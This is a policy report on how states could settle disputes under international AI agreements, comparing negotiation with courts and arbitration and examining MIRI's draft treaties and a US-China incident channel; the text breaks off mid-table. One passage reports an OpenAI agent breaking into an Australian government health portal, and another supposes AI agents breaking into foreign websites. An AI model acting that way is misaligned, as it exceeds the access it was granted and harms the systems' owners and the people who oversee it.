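# Settling disputes under international AI agreements: outside judges or negotiation

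## How states settle treaty disputes, and what AI agreements add

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit, supervise or report on the development of artificial intelligence. The most ambitious proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. States that sign such an agreement will eventually disagree about whether one of them has broken it, what a term means, or whether the terms still fit the technology. Some people think the agreement should have precise rules and an outside body with the power to decide, while others think the states should settle their disputes by negotiation. This debate is much older than AI, as are nearly all the procedures that either side would use.

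The UN Charter requires states to settle their disputes peacefully but lets them choose how. Under general international law, no state has to go before a judge unless it has agreed to. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) describes the options, from direct talks to permanent courts.

### The range of procedures

Ranked roughly by how much control the disputing states give up, the main procedures are these:

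| Procedure | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The disputing states, talking directly | Only if they reach an agreement |
| Mediation | The disputing states, with a go-between who may propose terms | Only if they accept the terms |
| Fact-finding (inquiry) | A commission reports on what happened, and the states decide what to do about it | Usually not |
| Expert determination | A technical expert answers one defined question | Yes, on that question |
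| Decision by a political council | Member states of the treaty, by vote or consensus | It depends on the treaty |
| Arbitration | A tribunal that the parties appoint for the case | Yes |
| Court | A permanent bench of judges | Yes |

According to the handbook, states settle most of their disputes through some form of negotiation, such as consultation, and they usually have to try it before anything more formal. The international court that sat between the world wars held that even a very short discussion meets this requirement if it ends in deadlock, so a state cannot keep a case out of court for years by insisting that talks have barely begun.

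A mediator carries messages and suggests compromises but cannot impose them, which can be an advantage when a binding ruling has failed. A 1977 arbitral award on the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, did not end the dispute between Argentina and Chile, and in January 1979 the two governments accepted Cardinal Antonio Samoré as mediator.

Fact-finding commissions deal with disputes about what happened. The states that met at The Hague in 1907 recommended them only for disputes "involving neither honour nor essential interests", and left each party free to ignore the report. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes a stricter procedure, under which the parties must treat the commission's findings of fact as conclusive unless they agree otherwise. Conciliation commissions are similar but also recommend a settlement, which is normally not binding.

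Expert determination comes from commerce. As O'Keefe explains in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on agreements made before advanced AI arrives, companies use it for valuations and technical questions because it is usually cheaper and quicker than arbitration. British courts overturn the expert's answer only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, partiality or a serious departure from instructions. In an AI agreement, the expert might determine how many operations a particular data centre performed in a given month. The analogy is imperfect because a company that ignores the expert can expect its opponent to go to a court or an arbitrator, while a state that does so may not face either.

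The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from the late 1940s until the World Trade Organization replaced it, shows how a political council works. A complaint could end in a vote of all the members, with one vote for each state. The trade lawyer John Jackson (1979), in *MTN and the Legal Institutions of International Trade*, a memorandum for the US Senate, pointed out that the United States had one vote among more than 80 while the members of the European Economic Community had nine. Jackson thought powerful states were unlikely to trust such a body with much authority. The panels that heard complaints before any vote had a similar problem, since most panellists were officials who represented their own governments at GATT. A council's decisions may also be non-binding. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang (2018), in *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral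 Treaties*, a study of 236 treaties, cite a 2006 convention on rail freight under which a committee of member states can only make recommendations.

Arbitration and courts both produce binding decisions. In arbitration, the parties pick the arbitrators and have a large say in the questions and procedure, which appeals to governments that distrust judges they did not choose. A court already exists when the dispute begins, so it can respond faster to urgent requests, such as for an order to stop an activity while the case goes on.

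### Courts need consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, can hear a dispute between states only if all the parties have consented, whereas a national court can summon an unwilling defendant. The US Congressional Research Service, in *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), describes three ways for a state to consent. It can accept the court's authority in advance for disputes with any other state that has done the same. It can accept a clause in a particular treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the court. Or it can agree with its opponent to submit an existing dispute, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over a maritime boundary.

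Lawyers call consent given in advance compulsory jurisdiction, because one state can then bring a case without the other's fresh agreement. With Iceland's declaration of February 2026, 75 states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in general terms (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, and China is not on the United Nations list of accepting states. Britain accepts, except that the court can rule on a nuclear disarmament dispute only when all five of the nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty take part, as the Australian magazine Inside Story reported. An AI agreement that relied on general acceptance would therefore not cover the two leading AI powers, so it would need its own jurisdiction clause.

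The wording of that clause would matter a good deal. Under the Genocide Convention, any party to a dispute can take it to the ICJ. Under the 1985 convention against apartheid in sports, disputes "shall" go to the same court, but only with "the mutual consent" of both sides. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang observe that this makes the procedure voluntary, despite the word "shall". Other treaties let a state opt out of all or part of the clause. The Law of the Sea Convention, for example, allows states to exclude disputes about military activities. A government that classed its frontier AI work as military could use a similar exception in an AI agreement to keep the most important disputes away from judges.

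A procedure can also be compulsory without being binding. Under a 2003 agreement on the Asian highway network, one state can force another into conciliation, but either state can disregard the result.

### Verification, adjudication and enforcement

An AI agreement would involve three jobs that people often confuse. Verification is finding out what happened, adjudication is deciding whether it broke the agreement, and enforcement is responding if it did. For example, verification could be a satellite picking up the heat from an undeclared data centre. Adjudication would then be a ruling that the government should have declared the site, and enforcement would be cutting off its supply of chips until it does.

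One institution need not do all three. The ICJ has no inspectors and no police. If a state ignores a judgment, its opponent can ask the UN Security Council to act, but any permanent member can veto action. The Associated Press, in *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026), reported that Russia, a permanent member, was still attacking Ukraine in violation of an ICJ order. This is strong evidence that a ruling alone does not guarantee compliance. It does not show whether judges can work out who is in the right, because the order was an interim one, made without deciding the merits of the case.

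### Four kinds of dispute

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (The number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute, which engineers measure in FLOP.) They could fall out in at least four ways:

- Over fact. B believes that A has carried out a secret training run above the limit. A denies it.
- Over meaning. A takes a finished model and puts it through months of further practice on programming problems. A counts only the original run as training, while B adds the two together.
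- Over changed circumstances. Developers learn to build, with a tenth of the computation, models as capable as those the limit was supposed to prevent. B calls the limit obsolete. A, which has the better engineers, is happy with it as it stands.
- Over a response. B concludes that A has cheated and stops selling it chips. A says that the retaliation is out of all proportion and itself breaks the agreement.

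Engineers with access to the site could settle the dispute over fact, and lawyers are well placed to say what "training" means. An outsider would find it harder to settle the dispute over changed circumstances, because a judge who applies the limit as written has no authority to write a better one. Jackson similarly separated trade disputes about how to apply a rule from those about what the rule should be, and expected negotiation to remain the main and often the only way to handle the second kind. International law has a doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), that can release a state from a treaty when circumstances change dramatically. But a release would leave the parties with no limit, which is probably not what B wanted. The dispute over fact has to be settled before the one over retaliation, because nobody can say whether B overreacted without knowing whether A cheated.

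### What the parties know and what they can prove

B may know about the secret training run because an engineer in A's laboratory is spying for B. Both A and B are then certain of the violation, but B cannot show a tribunal its evidence without exposing the spy.

Economists who study contracts would call this violation observable but not verifiable. The parties themselves know of it, but B cannot prove it to an outside decision-maker with evidence it is willing to show. O'Keefe takes the distinction from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, who gives the example of a seller's costs, which may include lost opportunities that both parties understand but that a court would find hard to measure.

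Negotiators can act on information that the parties can observe but cannot prove to a tribunal. B can tell A in private that it knows about the violation, and A can quietly stop. A tribunal with only an accusation and a denial would probably have to find for A. How often this would happen depends on what outsiders can establish about AI development. The word "verification" can also cause confusion, because arms control specialists use it in a weaker sense, for evidence that satisfies the other party, and in that sense B has already verified the violation.

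### Jackson's two kinds of diplomacy

The contrast between judges and bargaining owes much of its present form to Jackson, who in the 1979 memorandum distinguished "rule oriented" from "power oriented" diplomacy. In Jackson's example, one country restricts imports of radios from another, and the exporter complains. In power-oriented diplomacy, the two negotiate based on their relative strength. Foreign aid, military manoeuvres and threats against other exports all figure in the talks, and a small country hesitates to challenge a large one on which its trade depends. In rule-oriented diplomacy they also negotiate, but both expect an impartial third party to decide the case if they fail to agree, so they argue about what the treaty requires and settle according to how they think the ruling would go.

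Under Jackson's approach, diplomats would still settle most disputes privately, and judges would mainly influence the terms. Trade dispute settlement moved in this direction. *Dispute Settlement and the WTO* describes GATT practice shifting gradually towards rule orientation over four decades, particularly in the 1980s, and *John Jackson and WTO Dispute Settlement* (2016) gives Jackson's criticism of the old system some of the credit for persuading influential governments to seek change.

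It is less clear that the lesson applies to AI, for reasons Jackson himself gives. In the memorandum, he accepts that traditional diplomacy may be good enough for military and defence matters, where governments deal mainly with each other. He argues that trade is different because thousands of private firms plan around the rules and governments find it hard to keep major trade measures secret. Frontier AI shares features of both. As in trade, private companies do most of the work and invest years ahead. But governments increasingly treat AI as a security matter, and a company can train a model in secret, whereas customs officers have to apply a tariff openly.

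AI also makes it harder to write a treaty that covers future events. O'Keefe distinguishes three difficulties. The drafters may not know which of several known outcomes will occur, they may not know what the possible outcomes are, and an outcome they did foresee may turn out to be unlike anything in their experience. A treaty cannot have clauses for outcomes that nobody thought of, so it has to specify who will make decisions later. Proposals for new AI bodies have not settled this. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 of them, leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or by majority, and how they should update their mandates.

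### Two positions and two choices

Some favour precise rules and third-party adjudication, in which a body outside the dispute makes a binding decision. They want every state to know in advance what it may not do, and they want someone impartial to test any accusation one state makes against another. Otherwise, they argue, the stronger state's version will prevail, weaker states will see little reason to join, and a government that has cheated can keep denying it.

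Those who favour negotiation want the disputing states to reach a settlement themselves, with or without a mediator, and want either state to be free to refuse any proposal. They doubt that a major power will let foreign judges rule on its most important technology, or that the best evidence will reach a courtroom. Negotiators can use secret information, trade concessions and revise a limit that no longer makes sense. A state also has a reason to keep a settlement it has agreed to.

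States designing an agreement make two separate decisions: how precise its terms are, and who settles disputes about them. Describing this as a choice between rules and bargaining, as people often do, combines the two. A rule fixes in advance what the parties may not do, typically with a number. A standard states a principle for someone to apply later, such as "reasonable precautions". Either outsiders or the parties themselves can apply both kinds of term. O'Keefe describes construction projects in which panels of neutral experts apply terms as loose as "equitable" and "workmanlike quality". A 1994 model oil and gas contract with Qatar instead pairs a precise term with negotiation. If customs duties rise above a stated percentage, the two sides must negotiate in good faith towards an equitable solution. An AI agreement could likewise have a strict compute limit that only the parties interpret,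 or a duty of reasonable precautions that a tribunal applies.

The two decisions affect each other. A judge who applies a vague standard decides most of what it means, and so has far more power than one who checks a number. A government that would accept an outside ruling on how many computing operations it used might well refuse one on whether its precautions were reasonable. If the parties settle the dispute themselves, a vague term tends to help whichever of them would lose less by walking away.

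## What existing and proposed AI agreements say about disputes

Existing AI agreements between governments mostly leave the parties to settle disputes themselves. Proposals for stricter agreements tend to focus on what to forbid and how to check it. The fullest treatment of disputes comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Articles X to XII cover inspections, disputes and the use of force.

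Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring, supervised by an Executive Council of governments. The 10^24 limit is strict, at a hundredth of the limit in the earlier example of states A and B. Developers had already passed it by 2025, for instance with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

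### From a complaint to a penalty

Suppose B suspects that A has an undeclared data centre. The procedure would run like this:

1. B notifies A and sends a copy to the Council and to the head of the technical body. A has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and 5 days to provide an explanation.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy B, it can ask the Council for help. The Council shares whatever relevant information it has, and can ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and propose a solution. B can also ask for a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at short notice of a site that another party suspects.
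3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, make A give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which go as far as military strikes.

Scher and colleagues took the outline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and halved the time because AI moves faster. They hope the process will be quick enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But both deadlines apply to A's reply. The Council has no deadline for its decision, so the case could remain undecided for months even if A answers on time. The three articles also don't specify how much proof the Council needs, whether it must give reasons, or whether anyone can appeal.

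Careful drafting makes some disputes easier to settle. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so B would have to show that the run took place but not what A intended by it. Further training of a finished model has its own limit of 10^23 operations, which settles A and B's earlier argument about whether to count such training towards the original run. Disputes over which research the agreement restricts are harder to prevent with a numerical limit. They would go to a division of the technical body in which every party has a representative, and any Council member could veto the outcome.

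### Who decides

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either member can block an inspection of its own sites. Penalties probably require consensus too. The draft requires it for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word, and a lawyer might argue that finding a violation is a reaction to a complaint and so doesn't need consensus. While the Council has only two members, requiring a majority instead would make no difference, because a majority of two is both of them.

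How far the process resembles adjudication depends on who is in the dispute:

- If neither state is on the Council, the United States and China decide jointly. This is third-party adjudication, even though the judges are governments with interests of their own.
- If a Council member accuses a state outside the Council, the accuser votes on its own complaint and has to persuade only one other government. The accused has no vote.
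- If anyone accuses a Council member, the accused can veto the inspection and, on the natural reading, the finding and the penalty too.

Nearly every state would therefore face outside judges, but the two with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, would not. Under Article XI, the Council would "assist in adjudicating and clarifying" a concern. In a dispute with each other, the two countries would in effect negotiate, with a deadline for the first reply and a technical staff available to help.

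Scher and colleagues made this choice deliberately, because they want decision-making power to reflect strength in AI and expect both governments to insist on checking compliance for themselves. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, unfiltered, and each would combine it with its own intelligence. The draft therefore does much more to let the two powers observe violations than to let anyone else verify them. That seems reasonable if the main difficulty is getting both to sign, but it helps little if they disagree about what the same evidence shows.

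A veto preserves the default outcome, and the draft sets different defaults for declared and secret activities. A declared training run above 10^22 operations cannot start without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the more suspicious government can block it. If the parties disagree about inspecting a suspected secret site, no inspection takes place, which favours the accused government. The draft is therefore stricter about activities that a state declares than about those it hides. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and every party would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection.

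The host of an approved inspection has 24 hours to grant access, and during that time officials from another party can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the number.

### Acting first and answering later

Article XII allows a state to take Protective Actions itself, without waiting for the Council, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on particular facilities. Force should be a last resort, and except in emergencies the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement of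 its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate for a "measured" action that meets these requirements.

The Council reviews the action afterwards and can impose the same penalties as for any other violation if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. By then the attacker has already done the damage, relying on its own reading of the evidence. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can also veto an unfavourable finding. If B destroyed a data centre in A and was wrong about what was inside, A would say the attack did not meet the conditions under which it had promised not to retaliate, and the question would go back to the same Council.

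Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and cite Israel's and then America's air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. They argue that an explicit threat deters cheating better than an implicit one, and that written conditions help prevent abuse. This is a fair answer to those who would leave force out of the treaty, but a weaker one to those who would require the Council's approval for any non-emergency strike. With a two-member Council, that requirement would rule out every non-emergency strike on a member, which may be why the treaty leaves the decision to the state that acts.

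### A Council that can outvote the accused

MIRI has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The complaint procedure, deadlines and penalties are the same, but the Council is very different. Five of its 15 seats go automatically to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten members, spread across regions, for two-year terms.

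No member of this Council has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, which means eight votes if every member takes part. The United States could not block an inspection of its own sites, and it would need the votes of seven other governments to get one in China.

This is closer to adjudication, but it is still a political council. Members may vote with their allies or trade votes, and no rule stops the accuser or the accused from voting. The accused can also still cause delay, because this version too requires it to approve the inspectors. The treaty's agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors in advance to avoid last-minute arguments, but neither version has a rule for a state that accepts nobody.

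In the version with more members, the agency shares what it learns about declared training runs only if it concludes that a run broke the treaty. It then gives every party enough information to judge independently. The United States and China would therefore receive less information than under the two-member draft. They would also have one vote each, as every member did in GATT. Because this version could lead to a finding against a superpower, a superpower has more reason to refuse it.

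### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Under Article 29, which is one sentence long, parties that disagree about the interpretation or application of the convention are to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. These include the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the member governments, which may help them reach a friendly settlement. The article gives no state the right to take another to a court or tribunal, and it sets no deadlines or penalties.

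The convention's subject partly explains this. It mainly obliges governments to protect people from AI that threatens their rights or democratic institutions, and governments seldom sue each other over how they treat their own citizens. The convention would also be of little use for disputes about frontier AI, because states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, it does not cover national defence, and China took no part in the negotiations.

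The United States and China have agreed to less than this between themselves. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Scher and colleagues had listed AI hotlines between the two governments among the steps to take before any treaty.

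The announcement did not settle what counts as an incident or who would staff the line in each country, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health portal in June. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then need to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other.

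A channel like this could prevent some disputes, such as one in which a government mistakes runaway software for a deliberate attack. Even that would require the government receiving the call to believe it. The channel does not settle disagreements, and the United States and China already had a serious one when they set it up. On 8 September, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The September commitments on AI include no forum where either country could take that dispute.

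Progress since then has been slow. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the direct line as something the talks aimed to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, the AI result he emphasised was an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

The scope of this understanding is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent applying it to "any military decisions" but, in the same sentence, ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". An AI system that ordered a small drone raid by itself would break the understanding if it covers all military decisions, but might not if it covers only major actions. Nobody can check the wording, because no written statement after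 the talks included the understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a tribunal is unlikely to come from this administration.

Either government can also stop answering. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. This is only one precedent, but it suggests that an AI channel might close during a political crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

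### Other proposals

Several other plans would create a body to judge AI developers or national regulators, which affects disputes between states only indirectly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a set amount of training compute, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of a company's models, security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This gives technical experts power over developers, but a government that suspected another country's institute of protecting a leading domestic company would need a further procedure to settle the dispute.

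*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) instead proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries for meeting safety standards. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. Withholding a certificate would in effect be a ruling that a country had broken the rules, so the organisation would be deciding disputes about compliance even without a formal procedure for them. Enforcement would be fairly simple, because each member controls its own borders.

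At least one plan includes a court. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, calls for an International AI Tribunal alongside the bodies that would set and enforce limits on AI.

Others favour a framework convention, in which states agree on general aims and add detailed protocols later. The usual model is the UN climate convention of 1992. Its parties negotiate first, and after twelve months either side can insist on conciliation. A state can accept a court's jurisdiction or arbitration in advance, but few have. AI changes quickly, so an AI agreement that copied these terms would probably need a much shorter wait than twelve months.

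Trade agreements have stronger procedures, but their AI provisions are either vague or not about safety. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, includes an article on AI and a procedure for arbitration. But the article only asks members to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI, and an arbitrator would find it hard to rule that a government had not tried hard enough. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a firmer rule, which bars governments from making a company hand over its source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling its software. Regulators and courts can still demand them in a particular investigation. An independent panel can hear a complaint, and the winner can withdraw trade benefits if the loser does not comply. But this rule limits governments' access to software,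 and a safety agreement would need to give inspectors access.

The table compares the main texts on how they would handle a dispute between states.

| Agreement or proposal | Who decides | Deadlines | Does the result bind? | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | 36 hours to acknowledge and 5 days to explain; none for the Council | Orders on monitoring and hardware do; calls for sanctions or force do not | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, Protective Actions |
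| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A 15-member Council, by majority | The same | The same | The same |
| Council of Europe convention | The parties | None | Only if they agree | None |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | None announced | No | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes judge models; no clear answer for disputes between states | Not specified | A pause would bind the developer | A pause in development |
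| Certification of countries | The certifying organisation | Not specified | Through members' import laws | Loss of access to markets |
| Framework convention on the climate model | The parties, then a conciliation commission | 12 months before conciliation | No, unless both have accepted a court or arbitration | A recommendation |
| US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement | An independent panel | 150 days for the panel's first report | Yes, on pain of retaliation | Withdrawal of trade benefits |

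## The case for precise rules and outside judges

The case for precise rules and outside judges is mostly about incentives, and it doesn't require judges to be wise or governments to be law-abiding. It has four premises. A promise is more credible if someone else can declare it broken. An impartial finding helps other states respond together, so fewer of them feel they have to act alone. Treaty drafters can't foresee everything, so they should leave some questions to someone who can decide them later and will know more. Fixed terms protect whichever side falls behind. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the last one fails if power shifts far enough.

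### Why a state would want a judge

Suppose state A promises state B that it will keep its training runs below 10^26 operations. If only A can say whether it has kept the promise, B has little reason to rely on it or to limit its own training in return. So A may gain by accepting a judge who could rule against it. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that the right to be sued is valuable, and Crooked Timber's *The sources of international law* (2007) applies this to governments, arguing that a completely unconstrained government can't make a commitment that others will believe. Opinio Juris' *Why Do States Create New International Courts and Tribunals?* (2006) lists other explanations scholars give, including that courts provide neutral information and fill gaps in the rules.

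Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, argue that a ruling can put pressure even on a state willing to ignore it, because it informs others about the breach. Many breaches are ambiguous, and other governments need time and effort to work out what happened and whether the treaty forbade it. A tribunal investigates and publicly names the state at fault, which makes sanctions more likely and hurts that state's reputation with governments it may want to deal with later. Groups inside the country that favour compliance can also cite the ruling against their own government.

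To put made-up numbers on this, suppose cheating would gain A 15, and a reputation for cheating would cost it 30. If there is a one-in-three chance that other governments conclude A cheated, the expected cost is 10 and cheating pays. If a tribunal raises the chance to two in three, the expected cost is 20 and cheating doesn't pay, even though nobody can force A to do anything. But the tribunal has to be fairly good at establishing what happened, and A has to care what other governments think. (Setting up a tribunal also has costs, which the legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds can exceed the gains.)

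A state might stop caring about its reputation if AI made it powerful enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a compute limit between China and the NATO countries. On Finke's deliberately pessimistic assumptions, reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describe a "power shift problem". States usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with whoever broke it, but a country with an overwhelming advantage may not need those dealings. Patell and Guest think such a country would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, and they are unsure whether such an advantage is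 possible. Still, a tribunal seems least useful for the promise that rivals would worry about most, a promise about how a state will behave once it has that advantage.

Scholars also disagree about how independent the judges should be. In *A Theory of International Adjudication*, Posner and Yoo (2004) accept that neutral tribunals can help states, for example by supplying expertise on where a border should run, but think tribunals work best when the disputing states appoint the judges for that one dispute. Judges with fixed terms, they argue, may follow their own ideals or the interests of outsiders, and governments will then avoid them. Posner and Yoo admit that the evidence doesn't allow a firm conclusion. Helfer and Slaughter, replying to a later version of the argument, say that a judge who defers to the parties' wishes during a dispute can do little to make their earlier promises credible.

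Even so, Helfer and Slaughter expect states to choose independent courts mainly when many states are trying to cooperate. They think arbitration, or judges closer to the parties, can work between two states. An AI agreement could fit either case. If it is really a bargain between the United States and China that other countries have signed, their theory suggests arbitration. If it requires dozens of states to change their domestic laws to reduce a danger they all share, it looks more like the treaties for which they expect an independent court.

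### What a ruling does for other states

B could also punish A by itself, without a court. In *On the Role and Design of Dispute Settlement Procedures*, the trade economists Maggi and Staiger (2008) explain that this is enough if both states are patient, because each values the future cooperation that the other would withdraw. Patient states don't even need a written treaty. Impatient states may need other countries to join in the punishment, but those countries may not know what the two states wanted from each other. A written treaty, and a court that can fill its gaps, give them that information.

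Governments racing to build advanced AI are likely to be impatient. A government that expects a decisive lead within two years won't worry much about trade it might lose in the fifth. If A thinks this way, B would need help, perhaps from a country C that sells A chipmaking equipment. But if B says that A has cheated, and A says that B wants an excuse to cripple a competitor, C can't tell who is right. C would also lose money by stopping its sales, so it will probably wait. A finding from a body that C trusts would remove the uncertainty, and C would know that other suppliers had seen the same finding. C would still lose money by stopping its sales, however, and might prefer to keep its customer.

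A ruling might help even if nobody punishes the side that ignores it. Ginsburg, in *Adjudicating in anarchy*, treats some disputes as coordination problems. In the Hawk/Dove game, each side wants the other to back down, but both do worst if neither does. If a tribunal announces that A is in the right, B expects A to stand firm and A expects B to yield, so each has a reason to act on the ruling. A dispute over whether further training of a finished model counts towards a limit could be like this, if both governments would rather concede the point than lose the agreement.

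The strongest argument for an impartial finding is that it lessens the pressure on B to act alone. If B can expect a ruling and then support, it has less reason to sabotage a data centre on its own evidence. If it later retaliates, other states are less likely to see that as aggression. But this works only if B can safely wait. Even the 150 days that a trade panel has for its first report could outlast the training run B is worried about.

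A tribunal can also weaken B's position. If B can't reveal its evidence and the tribunal finds the case unproven, A will call this an acquittal, and B will find it harder to recruit allies than if it had never complained. A state that relies heavily on secret intelligence might therefore prefer no tribunal.

### Leaving some decisions for later

AI will change in ways that nobody can write into a treaty today. O'Keefe argues that the parties can still commit now to obey certain decisions that someone will make later, with knowledge the parties currently lack. They also set standards in advance to limit what the later decider can do. O'Keefe calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission".

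For example, A and B could agree on a limit of 10^26 operations and state that its purpose is to prevent models above some level of capability. Every six months, a panel of engineers would reset the limit to serve that purpose, within a fixed range of 10^25 to 10^27. The parties would not have to predict how efficient training will become, and neither could use a change in efficiency as an excuse to reopen the whole agreement.

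The standards have to be definite enough for a tribunal to apply. O'Keefe describes an American case from 1981 in which an author and a publisher had promised to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract. The court refused to enforce the promise because it had nothing to measure their efforts against. Another American court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the customs of the book trade gave the words a meaning. Frontier AI has fewer settled customs than publishing, so a treaty under which a tribunal enforces "reasonable precautions" should probably specify which tests, security measures or published standards count.

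O'Keefe's argument doesn't require a court, because renegotiation can also bring in new knowledge. So can an option, which lets one party decide later whether to take up a fixed offer. But talks can fail, and some arbitrators have held that a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree. International law's own remedy for changed circumstances, *rebus sic stantibus*, is a weak substitute. O'Keefe cites a 2004 review that found no state had ever invoked it successfully in court. Commercial contracts often guard against failed talks by sending the dispute to an arbitrator. A third party is useful here mainly because it can decide when the parties can't agree.

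Governments may not want to hand over this much power. Finke also wants to postpone the hardest question, when to relax a compute limit, but would not let outsiders decide it. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions, which would then need the parties' approval. Finke's reason is that signatories will disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that an organisation acting alone could set conditions that are too lax or too strict. Even a council of experts might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the governments that appointed it.

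Finke's design can lead to deadlock. If the parties can't agree on conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Extending it requires agreement, so a government that wants to end the limit can refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. O'Keefe's approach avoids this, but only for governments that will accept decisions they dislike. A narrow mandate, like that of the panel that can move the limit only between 10^25 and 10^27, would make such decisions easier to accept.

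### Which jobs to give the court

How much freedom a court should have depends on how good its information is. Maggi and Staiger work this out in a mathematical model of trade disputes designed with the World Trade Organization in mind.

In the model, an importing government chooses between free trade and protection. Protection always benefits the importer and hurts the exporting government. It is better for the two combined when the importer gains more than the exporter loses. The governments would like a treaty that allows protection in exactly those cases, but describing them all would be impractical. So they choose one of three simpler treaties. A rigid one always requires free trade. A vague one allows protection only if there is "substantial injury" to the domestic industry, a term whose meaning is clear in extreme cases and debatable in the rest. An empty one leaves the importer free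 to choose.

They also choose what the court may do:

- It can enforce clear terms and do nothing else.
- It can interpret vague terms.
- It can fill gaps where the treaty is silent.
- It can grant exceptions to rigid terms.

Both governments know how much each of them gains or loses. The court sees the circumstances but not these amounts. It investigates, gets an imperfect indication of which policy is better for the two governments combined, and rules for that policy. Its ruling is at worst as accurate as a coin toss. If there is a dispute, each government pays its own costs.

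The best combination depends on the court's accuracy:

| Accuracy of the court | Best treaty | Best job for the court |
|---|---|---|
| High | One that leaves gaps | Fill the gaps |
| Middling | A vague one | Interpret it |
| Low | A vague or rigid one | Enforce only what is clear |

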